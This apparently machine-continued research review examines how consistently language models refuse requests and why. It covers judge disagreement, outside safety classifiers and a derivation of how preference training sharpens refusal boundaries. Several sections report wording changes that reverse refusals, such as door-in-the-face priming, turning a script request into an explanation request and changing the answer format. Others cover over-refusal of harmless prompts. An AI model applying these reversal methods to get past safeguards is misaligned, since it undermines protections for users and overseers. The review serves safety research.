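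Judges rarely disagree about a flat refusal. They disagree more about borderline replies, where a model may give a general overview, leave out the crucial step or offer a safer version of the task, because the label depends on how much help a judge considers enough. One of Larsen's two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with 92% of the refusal labels given by the other, Llama 3.1 70B, but with only 71% of its partial-answer labels.

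Judges also have the most trouble with borderline requests that a model can partly fulfil. In the main experiment of *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, which tested the effect of earlier turns in a conversation, each prompt asked for a single name, such as the least honest company in an industry. Most models sometimes complied and sometimes did not, yet the judges agreed on at least 96.8% of the replies, because a reply either gives a name or it doesn't. They agreed on 85.0% to 94.1% of the replies to the mixed benchmark prompts, which mostly asked for instructions, code or usable text.

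If judges disagree about even a few replies per hundred, many prompts can appear to have mixed verdicts. Suppose a model gives four similar half-refusals to a prompt, and the judges disagree about one such reply in ten. The chance that they disagree about at least one of the four is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so the permissive rule would count about a third of such prompts as mixed even though the model responded in much the same way each time. Some of the rise from 10% to 30% is therefore probably due to the judges. The strict rule can err in the other direction, because it may drop many prompts on which the model's responses really did vary.

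### Refusals that come from outside the model

*Door-in-the-Face Requests* also measured how often a commercial model's refusals come from the safety filters around it rather than from the model itself. The providers' status codes show whether a classifier stopped the prompt, the model wrote a refusal, or a filter removed the finished reply. For Opus 5, the classifier stopped 794 of the 7,664 prompts, including 517 that the benchmarks label as benign. The model itself wrote 790 refusals, so half of the refusals a user would have seen came from the classifier. On OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier produced nearly three quarters of them.

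The other services had far fewer such blocks. GPT-5.6 sol had 146, the two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and the input classifier stopped nothing for Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. The retest covered only refusals the models wrote themselves, so its 10.1% for Opus 5 applies to the model rather than the whole service.

An outside classifier can make an inconsistent model look consistent. If the classifier blocks a prompt with probability b and the model would comply with probability p, the service complies with probability (1 − b)p. A classifier that scores only the prompt and applies a fixed cutoff gives the same result each time, so b is either 0 or 1. When b is 1, the service always refuses, even if the model alone would comply half the time. Repeated refusals from a service therefore don't show that the model itself refuses consistently.

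The software around a model does not always make a service more consistent. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five production models with 30 questions about suicide, ranging from national statistics to questions that clinicians considered very dangerous to answer. They asked each question 100 times through the programming interface (API) that developers use and 100 times through the consumer app. A classifier recorded whether each reply answered the question directly, which could mean giving crisis resources to someone asking for help.

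| Direct answers in 100 tries | API (150 model–question pairs) | Consumer app (150 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 30 |
| 1 to 99 | 25 | 53 |
| 100 | 98 | 67 |

Switching from the API to the app sometimes reversed a unanimous result. Claude answered one very-high-risk question about firearms in all 100 API tries but in none of the 100 app tries. Mixed results were also more common in the apps, where 16% of pairs had between 10 and 90 direct answers, compared with 9% through the API. Apps can add hidden instructions, moderation and web search, and some of these may vary between conversations. In some indirect replies, for example, the chatbot said its search had found nothing.

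The peaks at 0 and 100 partly result from the choice of questions, since almost any model will state how many people die by suicide each year. Among the medium- and high-risk questions alone, 11 of the 75 API pairs (15%) had between 10 and 90 direct answers. Some of these mixed results may come from classifier errors, since the classifier matched human labels on 90% of replies to high-risk questions and on at least 95% at every other level. The API tests also ran at a temperature of 0.7, which tends to reduce the number of mixed results. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviews an earlier study of three chatbots that also asked each of its 30 questions 100 times. In that study, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the highest-risk ones.

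### What an average failure rate hides

Some studies that sample replies repeatedly report a model's average failure rate instead of how much its verdicts vary on each prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled four models 100 times on each of 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH, at a temperature of 0. A reply counted as a failure if it was harmful or incoherent, or if it didn't explicitly refuse a harmful request. Gemma 3n E4B failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 7.8%. Their rates of harmful replies were 5.4% and 1.3%. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were incoherent text, which is a different problem from inconsistency about whether to comply.

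A model's average failure rate doesn't show whether it responds consistently to the same prompt. A model with a failure rate of 19.5% might fail about one time in five on every prompt, or it might fail every time on about a fifth of the prompts and never on the others.

Broadwater also ran a conventional test with three replies per prompt, in which Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989, and concludes that such shallow tests hide real differences. But taking more samples should make an average more precise without pushing it up or down. The short test gave half credit to replies that merely failed to refuse. Scored the same way, the labels from Gemma's 100 samples average about 0.88, well below 0.978. Something besides the number of samples, perhaps a difference in grading, must explain much of the gap.

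As the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the average failure rate stayed roughly level for three of the four models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS. This is compatible with Larsen's finding that verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. If a model occasionally answers some prompts it always refused at lower temperatures, and occasionally refuses some it always answered, its consistency falls but its average failure rate barely changes.

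### "Near-deterministic" and "unstable" can describe the same model

Larsen concludes that refusal decisions are significantly unstable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that safety training may provide only "probabilistic suppression" of harmful replies, but warns that keyword judges can count incoherent text as a success for the attacker. Often, these conclusions seem to conflict with the claim that models refuse or comply almost deterministically only because the researchers count different things.

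A hypothetical model complies 0.1% of the time on 70 out of 100 prompts, 5% on another 20, and 40% on the last 10. Averaged across the prompts, a single reply matches the usual verdict, refusal, 95% of the time. The share of prompts on which the verdict changes at least once depends on how many times the researcher asks each one.

| Replies per prompt | Prompts with at least one change of verdict |
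|---|---|
| 2 | 7% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 100 | 37% |

Researchers could accurately describe this model as 95% consistent or as wavering on more than a third of prompts. The second figure grows as more replies are sampled, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so unrestricted sampling will eventually produce an exception to almost any verdict. Larsen found a similar gap. A single reply matched the majority label 92.4% of the time, while Llama's label changed at least once on 32% of the prompts.

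The evidence therefore supports calling models "near-deterministic" on most prompts, but on a minority they sometimes refuse and sometimes comply. The size of that minority is uncertain. It was about 7% to 14% in Larsen's tests, counting only prompts that scored below 0.8, and about 10% in the retest of refused prompts under strict labelling, but two or three times as large under looser definitions. The studies used different prompts, models, settings, judges and numbers of replies, so differences between these percentages don't show that one model is steadier than another.

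## How small changes of wording reverse the verdict

Repeating one prompt shows how consistent a model is, but the prompt has to vary to show how sharply the probability of compliance changes. A reversal is evidence of a steep boundary if a small change to the request moves that probability most of the way from 0 to 1. Few experiments measure how much the request changed, though most measure the shift in probability.

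### Asking for an explanation instead of instructions

The most complete reversal comes from *Door-in-the-Face Requests*, which retested refused prompts and found 400 cases in which a model refused a prompt only some of the time. Two language models judged what a fully cooperative answer to each prompt would contain. In 324 cases they agreed that it would be something usable, such as a procedure, a script or a template. For 265 of these cases, the researcher obtained a rewritten prompt that asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. Each model then received its rewritten prompts four times in new conversations. In 263 of the 265 cases, the two judges never agreed that a reply was a refusal. If replies on which the judges disagreed are counted as non-compliant, the figure is 257.

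Some of this could have been luck. Prompts chosen for an unusual result tend to give a more ordinary one next time (regression to the mean), so some of the originals would have received four answers out of four if resubmitted unchanged. To estimate how many, the researcher assumed that every refusal probability was equally likely before the retest. After r refusals in n replies, the probability then follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + n − r. For a prompt refused twice in four tries, this gives a 12% chance of four compliant replies in a row. Summed over all 265 prompts, the expected number with four compliant replies was 29.2, with a 95% range of 20 to 39.

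A second check doesn't assume anything about the distribution. When each original prompt was tried once more, 25.3% drew compliance, with an upper confidence limit of 31.0%. Four compliant replies in a row can't be more likely than one, so at most 31% of the prompts, or about 82, should have passed without rewriting. The observed number was 263, far above either figure.

The rewriting removed almost all the refusals, but this doesn't show that the boundary is steep, because nobody measured how far the rewriting moved the requests along the ten-point scale. In the logistic model, the change in log-odds is the steepness k multiplied by that distance. If we treat the averages as belonging to one typical prompt, compliance rose from about 25% to about 99%, or nearly 6 units of log-odds. With a gentle boundary (k = 1), the request would have to move about 6 points to produce this change, while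 with a steep one (k = 10), about 0.6 points would be enough.

Rewording a request for a script as a request for an explanation probably changed its meaning a lot, because an explanation doesn't give the person the script they wanted. Safety training may well teach models to treat the two requests differently. A useful control would be a paraphrase that still asks for the script, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests* acknowledges has not been tested. The verdict on the original prompts was also easy to change, because the study had picked prompts that the model already answered some of the time. It did not reword the much larger group of prompts that models refused at every try.

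The rewritten prompts also drew almost no mixed verdicts. If rewriting had changed nothing, about 187 of them should have drawn mixed verdicts again, but none did under the main counting rule and only six did under the stricter one. So the change from instructions to explanation was large compared with the width of the boundary between refusal and compliance, whatever that width is.

### The same words after a different conversation

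The main experiment in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* kept the request the same and changed what came before it. The door-in-the-face technique comes from social psychology and relies on people being more likely to grant a modest request if they have just refused a large one. In the original 1975 field experiment, the technique raised compliance from 16.7% to 50.0%.

The small request was for the name of one organisation, such as the funeral provider the model considered least honest with bereaved families. The large request was to rank every provider, declare the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed. In a third condition, the conversation began with a harmless factual question about the same kind of organisation. Nine models received 60 such requests, ten times in each condition.

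| Model | Complied when asked directly | After a harmless question | After the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
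| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The large request raised compliance on Opus 5 and almost eliminated it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models had started from similar rates. The change was larger on Opus 5 in percentage points, but about twice as large on Gemini 3.1 Pro in log-odds (roughly −2.9 against +1.5). The harmless question lowered compliance on every model, including Haiku 4.5, where it fell from nearly a third to almost zero. In another test, a large request on an unrelated topic raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 and lowered it by 30.5 points on Haiku 4.5.

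These effects may be specific to this kind of request. When the researcher tried the technique on prompts from public benchmarks, no model complied significantly more often. Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often, but with only 30 prompts, that drop could be due to chance.

Some requests to Opus 5 must have moved only part of the way from never to always. Its average of 65.8% doesn't show this, but the spread of the changes across requests does. If every request had either stayed where it was or gone from never to always, an average rise of 36.5 points would have given the changes a standard deviation of about 48 points, since √(0.365 × 0.635) = 0.48. The actual standard deviation, after subtracting sampling noise, was 31.2 points.

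The same numbers give a minimum for how many requests changed by an amount strictly between 0 and 100 points. Let d be the change in one request's compliance probability. The quantity d − d² is zero when d is 0 or 1, and it is never more than 0.25. Its average here was 0.365 − (0.365² + 0.312²), or about 0.134, so the minimum is 0.134/0.25, or just over half of the requests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the standard deviation was at most 35.5 points, the same calculation gives at least a fifth. Nearly all of Gemini's requests ended with a compliance probability close to zero, so most of the requests that changed by such an amount must have started at an intermediate probability.

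Even so, a partial change in compliance on one request can hide firm verdicts, because the model's first reply becomes part of the prompt for its second. Ten conversations about one request therefore contain ten different prompts for the second reply, and the study did not resample that reply with the first held fixed. Both judges classified Opus 5's first reply as a refusal in only 57.5% of the conversations. In many of the others, the model had already given some or all of the ranking. It complied with the small request 42.3% of the time after a clear refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise, which together produce the overall rate of 65.8%. The partly granted requests don't explain the whole gain, because even after a clear refusal, compliance was 27 points higher than when the model received the same requests directly.

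### Rewording a refused request

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, proposed a measure of how mixed a model's verdicts are among close variants of one prompt, called refusal boundary entropy. It uses the shares of variants that end in refusal, partial compliance and full compliance:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The result is 0 if every variant gets the same verdict and 1.58 if the three outcomes are equally common. A prompt with 21 refusals and 4 full answers scores 0.63.

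Heverin started with 65 harmful prompts that GPT-4o refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 refused, and made 25 variants of each. The variants gave the model a role, changed the scope of the request, added limits to it, or made it hypothetical or more abstract. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of its variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. The median entropy per prompt was zero for both models, yet 27.7% of the prompts for GPT-4o and 31.8% of those for GPT-4.1 had at least one variant that got some compliance.

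Those exceptions clustered on a minority of prompts. If GPT-4o had complied with 4.4% of variants at random, about 67% of its prompts would have had at least one exception, more than twice the actual share. The 18 prompts with exceptions averaged about four each, so the model still refused most of their variants.

The type of content requested affected compliance more than the style of rewording did. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 16.0% of the variants that asked for ransomware-related text, and GPT-4.1 with 24.0%. Neither model complied with any variant that asked for malware code. The style of rewording had a statistically significant but small effect, with a Cramér's V below 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

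Refusal boundary entropy doesn't measure steepness, because it doesn't account for how far each variant is from the original. Some of Heverin's variants were also requests for less, such as a general description instead of a working procedure, and a model that answers those hasn't necessarily changed its verdict on the original request. Heverin ran each variant only once, so some exceptions may be sampling variation. Larsen saw labels change on a similar share of prompts (32%, for a different model) without any rewording, so a study of rewording should also repeat the original prompt 25 times.

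Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied harmless prompts. They took 2,000 from overrefusal benchmarks and generated five paraphrases of each, for a total of about 10,000 after filtering. For each prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted and computed a "confusion" score. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals had a high confusion score, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

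That contrast is hard to interpret. The score adds up differences between the refused prompt and its accepted neighbours in word representations, predicted probabilities and perplexity (how surprising the text is to the model). It therefore rises as the prompts become less alike, but a contradiction is clearest when they are nearly identical. The neighbours can also be paraphrases of a different original. A simpler statistic would be the share of paraphrase groups in which the model refused some versions and accepted others.

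The paraphrases were loose, needing an embedding similarity of only 0.60 to be accepted, and the replies were labelled using a list of refusal phrases. For Mistral 7B, Anonto and colleagues also compared close paraphrases that sounded risky with ones that didn't. The model refused 9.8% of the 183 risky-sounding versions and 6.4% of the 171 others, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

A study that relies on a model to judge replies could record a reversal where the tested model refused both times, because the judge's score can change with the wording of the refusal. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3, a model that scores whether a reply is safe, on different phrasings of a refusal. The average score for each phrasing was between 0.96 and 0.99, where 1 is safest, but for some prompts changing the phrasing changed the score by more than 0.9.

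### Personas, answer formats and blank images

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open models to classify harmless or mildly sensitive texts as a particular kind of person would, such as a Muslim person or a woman. They combined 15 such personas with three tasks and nine wordings of the instructions. There were too many combinations to run them all, so they sampled ten for each text.

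The models refused to rate how offensive a text was 14.7% of the time on average. Adding a persona raised the rate from zero to 17.3% for Qwen1.5 32B. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% when the persona was a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 4.3% for a man. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less often than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models. Adding a persona changes more than the wording, though, because asking how a Black person would rate an insult invites the model to generalise about a group, and it might refuse for that reason.

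In a statistical comparison of four factors, the model influenced refusals most, followed by the task, the persona, and finally the wording of the instructions. But that ranking averages over many models that hardly ever refused, which hides the large effect of wording on those that did. A third of the wordings left the form of the answer open, and the rest demanded only a label. With the open wordings, Qwen1.5 32B refused 52.0% of the offensiveness prompts, and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7%. These figures are almost exactly three times the two models' overall rates, so nearly all of their refusals must have come from the open wordings. Demanding a label almost eliminated refusals, even though the text and the question stayed the same. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used greedy decoding and detected refusals by their opening phrases, so the result shows which verdict was more likely but not by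 how much.

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that changing the answer format a prompt asked for could also make many of them far more likely to comply with a harmful request, even when the intent stayed the same. The format may have this effect by changing the first words of the reply, which a later section covers.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that, in models that accept images as well as text, attaching a blank image to harmless requests raised the refusal rate by 20 to 39 percentage points. This is the clearest case of an irrelevant change affecting refusals. The increase depended on the image's shade and grew steadily with its size, from 23 points for the smallest white image to 36 for the largest. A person would see no difference in meaning between these prompts, which largely removes the problem of judging how far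 apart two prompts are. But these figures are averages over many requests, so the gradual rise could come from individual requests that each switch abruptly at a different image size.

### What a direct test would require

To test steepness directly, researchers would make one request more harmful in small steps, changing nothing else. They would sample the model many times at each step, at a temperature of 1, and fit the logistic curve to get k. They would repeat this for other requests.

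Making the steps is the hardest part, because a rewording that adds harm usually changes the topic, length or tone too. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) checked for this problem in a study of models' preferences rather than their refusals. It arranged options on seven-step ladders and asked a language model ten times, for each pair of neighbouring steps, whether anything besides the intended property had changed. A pair passed only if the model found no other change in at least eight of the ten answers. Using this check for refusals would also require people, or a model other than the one under test, to rate how harmful each step is, so that k has a scale.

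The steps must be small enough that some produce a mix of refusals and compliance, because only those steps can be used to estimate the slope. If a model refuses 100 times out of 100 at one step and complies 100 times out of 100 at the next, the log-odds of compliance have risen by at least about 7, but the true rise could be far larger. Testing several paraphrases at each step would show how much ordinary rewording moves the log-odds, for comparison. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a rough scale of this sort, from paraphrases that keep every person, event and action to versions that drop several of them.

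Each request also needs its own curve. Suppose ten requests each switch from compliance to refusal in a single jump, but at different points on the scale. The average refusal rate then rises in ten equal steps and looks gradual, even though every boundary is as steep as possible.

Finally, the test should include the same model before safety training, to show whether training made the boundary steeper. A base model rarely refuses, so its verdicts may all fall at one end of the scale. Researchers could instead compare the log-odds of a typical refusal sentence, or use the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning as the baseline.

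No published study appears to do all of this. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* uses different requests at each of its five levels of harm, so it can't follow one request across the boundary. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested OLMo-3 on a series of increasingly severe requests, but the refusal rate alternated between 0 and 17% instead of rising steadily, so there was no boundary to measure.

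*RefusalBench* comes closest to testing whether a small change of wording can switch a model between refusing and complying. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each with benign, borderline and dual-use versions that differ mainly in the target protein, and it sampled each version five times.

| Model | Refused, benign | Refused, borderline | Refused, dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
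| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |

Grok's log-odds of refusing rose by about 3.6 from benign to borderline and by 1.3 from borderline to dual-use. GPT-5.4 Mini's rose by about 1.4 at each step. Grok reacted much more strongly to the first change of protein than to the second, but three versions are too few to fit a curve with any confidence.

The averages also combine very different tasks. Across the four Claude models, refusal rates for the benign versions ranged from 10.1% for predicting a protein's structure to 100% for improving its stability. The models refused 100% of the borderline versions in seven of the eight task types and 35.0% in the other, writing analysis scripts. The boundary for a single task may therefore be much steeper than in the averages. Some of that steepness may come from the provider's filters, because *RefusalBench*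 measured the whole service. All 19 models it tested were already instruction-tuned, so the results can't show whether training sharpened the boundary.

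## How preference training amplifies small differences

Preference training may be one source of a steep boundary. When raters only slightly prefer refusal to compliance, the difference in reward is small, but the training objective turns it into a very large difference in probability. This argument rests on a short derivation that describes real models only if training gets close to the optimum, β is small, and the reward changes gradually near the boundary.

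### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

For one prompt, let π_ref(y) be the starting model's probability of giving the reply y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Preference training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. The probabilities π(y) must add up to one, so *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

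r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At the optimum, then, each reply's starting probability has been multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and rescaled. This is the softmax formula again, with β acting as a temperature on the reward. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

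Now suppose the model has only two possible replies, one that complies and one that refuses. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z, and taking logarithms leaves

z = z_ref + Δ/β.

Here z_ref is the log-odds of complying before training, z is the log-odds afterwards, and Δ is the reward for complying minus the reward for refusing. If the two rewards are equal, training leaves the odds unchanged.

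Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer one reply is the logistic function of the difference in reward, so Δ is the log-odds of the raters' preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example in which 80% of raters prefer one reply, which makes the reward difference log 4, or about 1.39. If the model started out equally likely to give either reply, dividing that difference by a β of 0.1 gives log-odds of 13.9, and the trained model would give the preferred reply 99.9999% of the time.

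| Raters who prefer the reply | Probability after training, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

A β of 1 reproduces the raters' split, and a smaller β exaggerates it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model would choose one of two synonyms nearly every time, even though raters barely care which it uses. In the table, a preference as weak as 51% leads to such a consistent choice only when β is closer to 0.01 than to 0.1.

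Real models can refuse or comply in many ways. The two-reply formula still holds if we give each group of replies a single effective reward, β log E[exp(r/β)], where E is the average over the starting model's replies in that group. When β is small, the replies with the highest rewards dominate this average. For example, if 1% of the compliant replies earn one unit more reward than the rest, a β of 0.1 raises the effective reward of complying by 0.54, though the plain average rises by only 0.01. Whether the trained model refuses or complies therefore depends mostly on how the rewards of the best refusals compare with those of the best compliant replies.

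### Steepness grows as well as certainty

Dividing by a small β also makes the verdict change more sharply between similar requests. Suppose Δ rises from −0.5 to +0.5 as a request is made more innocent. In the Bradley–Terry model, the share of raters who would rather see it answered rises from 38% to 62%, so opinion is divided throughout. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to comply or refuse on every version, the log-odds of compliance rise from −5 to +5, and the probability from 0.7% to 99.3%.

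In the logistic model of the boundary, let the reward difference grow by g for each point of harmlessness, and let k_ref be the starting model's steepness. The steepness after training is

k = k_ref + g/β.

So 1/β multiplies the steepness that comes from the reward, just as it multiplies certainty on a single prompt. With a β of 0.1, k is 10 if Δ rises from −0.5 to +0.5 over a single point of the ten-point scale, but only 1 if that rise takes the whole scale. The boundary's steepness therefore depends on both β and how fast raters' opinions shift.

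Small values of β also tend to make compliance probabilities bimodal across prompts. If the model is equally likely to comply or refuse on each prompt before training, the standard deviation of the log-odds across prompts equals the standard deviation of the reward difference Δ divided by β. The histogram of compliance probabilities has two peaks once this exceeds √2. At a β of 0.1, a standard deviation of about 0.14 in Δ is enough. With a standard deviation of 0.5, only about a third of the prompts would have a compliance probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The same mechanism could therefore produce consistency, bimodality and steepness.

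### Does training reach the optimum?

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how the odds change along the way when a model trains on reward alone. With only two replies, their equation reduces to

dz/dt = 2p(1 − p)Δ,

where t is training time. The log-odds move towards the reply with the higher reward, quickly when p is near 0.5 and very slowly when p is near 0 or 1. A model that learns from its own samples gets little information about a reply it almost never gives.

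Starting from even odds, the log-odds z satisfy z + sinh(z) = Δt. Reaching log-odds of 13.9 (about 99.9999%) takes more than 6,000 times as long as reaching 5 (about 99.3%). A KL penalty slows training further as the log-odds approach their target. The ratio is only a rough guide, because real optimisers rescale their updates and training on one prompt affects others. Still, it suggests that a model could reach 99% fairly early in training and never get near 99.9999%.

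Sinha and colleagues make the stronger claim that maximising expected reward inevitably causes collapse, with probability ratios growing exponentially, even when the rewards are equal. But with only two possible replies, the odds grow only in proportion to time, and equal rewards leave them unchanged. The claim about equal rewards holds when a third reply earns less, because the more probable of the two equally rewarded replies then gains probability faster.

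In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide some of the most useful evidence on real models, although their questions are about values rather than refusals. A typical question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. They used RLHF to train Llama-3.1 towards one side of each of six such value differences, and varied β and the raters' agreement. To simulate disagreement, they reversed the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions. They counted the new questions on which the model gave the trained side the higher probability.

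| Training labels favouring the trained side | Questions where that side was likelier, β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

(Dierking and colleagues define β as the reciprocal of the usual weight, so their 5 and 1,000 correspond to 0.2 and 0.001.)

Before training, the average was 50% by construction. With a β of 0.2 it hardly moved, and with a β of 0.001 a 75% majority had as much effect as a unanimous one. In the last row, where the reward models were trained on 55% majorities, they typically scored the two answers within 0.01 of each other and scored the trained side higher on about two thirds of the new questions. The language model favoured that side on 70% of them. It seems to have followed the sign of the reward difference even where the difference was tiny. The formula predicts this, since a difference of 0.01 divided by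 a β of 0.001 is 10 units of log-odds.

The weaker runs fit this explanation less well. For questions about accepting authority, the typical reward difference was 0.42, so a β of 0.1 should have moved the log-odds by about 4, but the model still favoured the same side as before training. Either its original preference was stronger than that, or training stopped short of the optimum. The measure also records only which answer was more likely, not how strongly the model favoured it, so a model that chose the trained side 51% of the time on every question would score the same as one that always chose it.

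### How small is β, and how smooth is the reward?

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. The developers of Index SLM used 0.1, which is at the top of that range. Some recent training has no KL penalty at all, including the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% majority implies a reward difference of 1.10. The reward models that Dierking and colleagues trained on 75% majorities had typical reward differences of only 0.03 to 0.26. With differences this small, a β of 0.1 would move the log-odds by between 0.3 and 2.6, far less than the 11 that a difference of 1.10 would produce. These reward models trained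 for just six or seven steps, and longer training might have widened the differences.

Raters disagree often enough for amplification to matter. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. If the split were the same on every pair, that rate would mean about 75% of raters chose the same reply. The real splits must vary from pair to pair, and the figure is not specific to choices between refusing and complying.

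The least tested assumption is that the reward changes smoothly. A reward model might give refusals nearly the same score across a wide range of requests, then drop the score abruptly at some wording. The boundary would already be sharp in the reward model, and preference training would only copy it. In a related result, Dierking and colleagues found that their reward models scored the majority's side higher on nearly all questions, even though a quarter of the labels favored the other side. The minority view was therefore mostly lost before the language model's training began. A researcher could test for a jump by writing one refusal and one answer for each step of a graded series of requests and plotting the difference between their scores. None of the studies discussed here has done this for refusals.

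### Consistent labels could have the same effect

A simpler explanation, which doesn't need amplification, is that the model is near-certain because its training examples all showed the same behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of −log π(y) over the replies in the training data, so the best fit gives each reply the same probability as its share of the data. If every request of a certain kind comes with a refusal, the best fit is to refuse that kind of request every time.

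The same explanation can account for a steep boundary. If the people writing the examples follow a policy with a harm threshold, their labels switch between refusal and compliance at that threshold. A logistic curve fits such labels better as its steepness, k, increases, so no finite k fits best. In practice, k would stay finite because training is limited and few examples lie close to the threshold.

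Dierking and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on unanimous labels, without a reward model or β. After three passes through the data, Llama-3.1 favoured the trained side on 100% of new questions, and most of the shift came early in the first pass. Answers in the model's own words also favoured that side, averaging 6.09 on a scale where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side. In the OLMo checkpoints compared earlier, refusals of harmful prompts also jumped during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began.

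Unanimous labels can also make β irrelevant in preference training. If every rater prefers the same reply, the Bradley–Terry difference in reward is infinite, and it stays infinite when divided by any β. This may be why Dierking and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini was almost completely one-sided after DPO at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 2.

One-sided labels alone do not create a boundary. After the supervised training, the Llama models could follow an instruction to take either side on only 0.9% of questions, down from 88% before. Their answers were consistent and barely changed with the wording. Dierking and colleagues then trained them to identify which answer expressed which view. The models still favoured the trained side by default on 90% of questions, but now followed instructions to take either side on 95%. A model can therefore have a firm default and still switch when the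 prompt changes, and here the two behaviours came from different kinds of training example. A safety-trained model likewise needs examples of both refusing and complying, ideally on similar requests, before it can have a steep boundary.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on mixed labels, using people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They measured the chance that two answers to the same question match, which for two options is the consistency measure p² + (1 − p)². Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from people in the same demographic group. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all four models were typically within 10% of the human figure on every survey, although one had first moved further away, to 2.2 times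 the human figure on one survey.

Supervised fine-tuning can widen or narrow the range of a model's output, moving it towards the variety in the training data. On programming problems, two of four models began with more varied solutions than human programmers and two with less varied ones, and training on human solutions moved all four towards the human level. Near-certain refusals after this stage would therefore suggest that nearly all the training examples for such requests were refusals.

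The two explanations lead to different predicted refusal rates on prompts where raters disagree. Suppose 75% of raters want a refusal. A model fine-tuned on replies in that proportion should refuse about 75% of the time. A model that reaches the preference-training optimum with a β of 0.1, having started with even odds of refusing, should refuse 99.998% of the time. On prompts where all raters want a refusal, both models should refuse almost always, so those prompts can't help distinguish the explanations.

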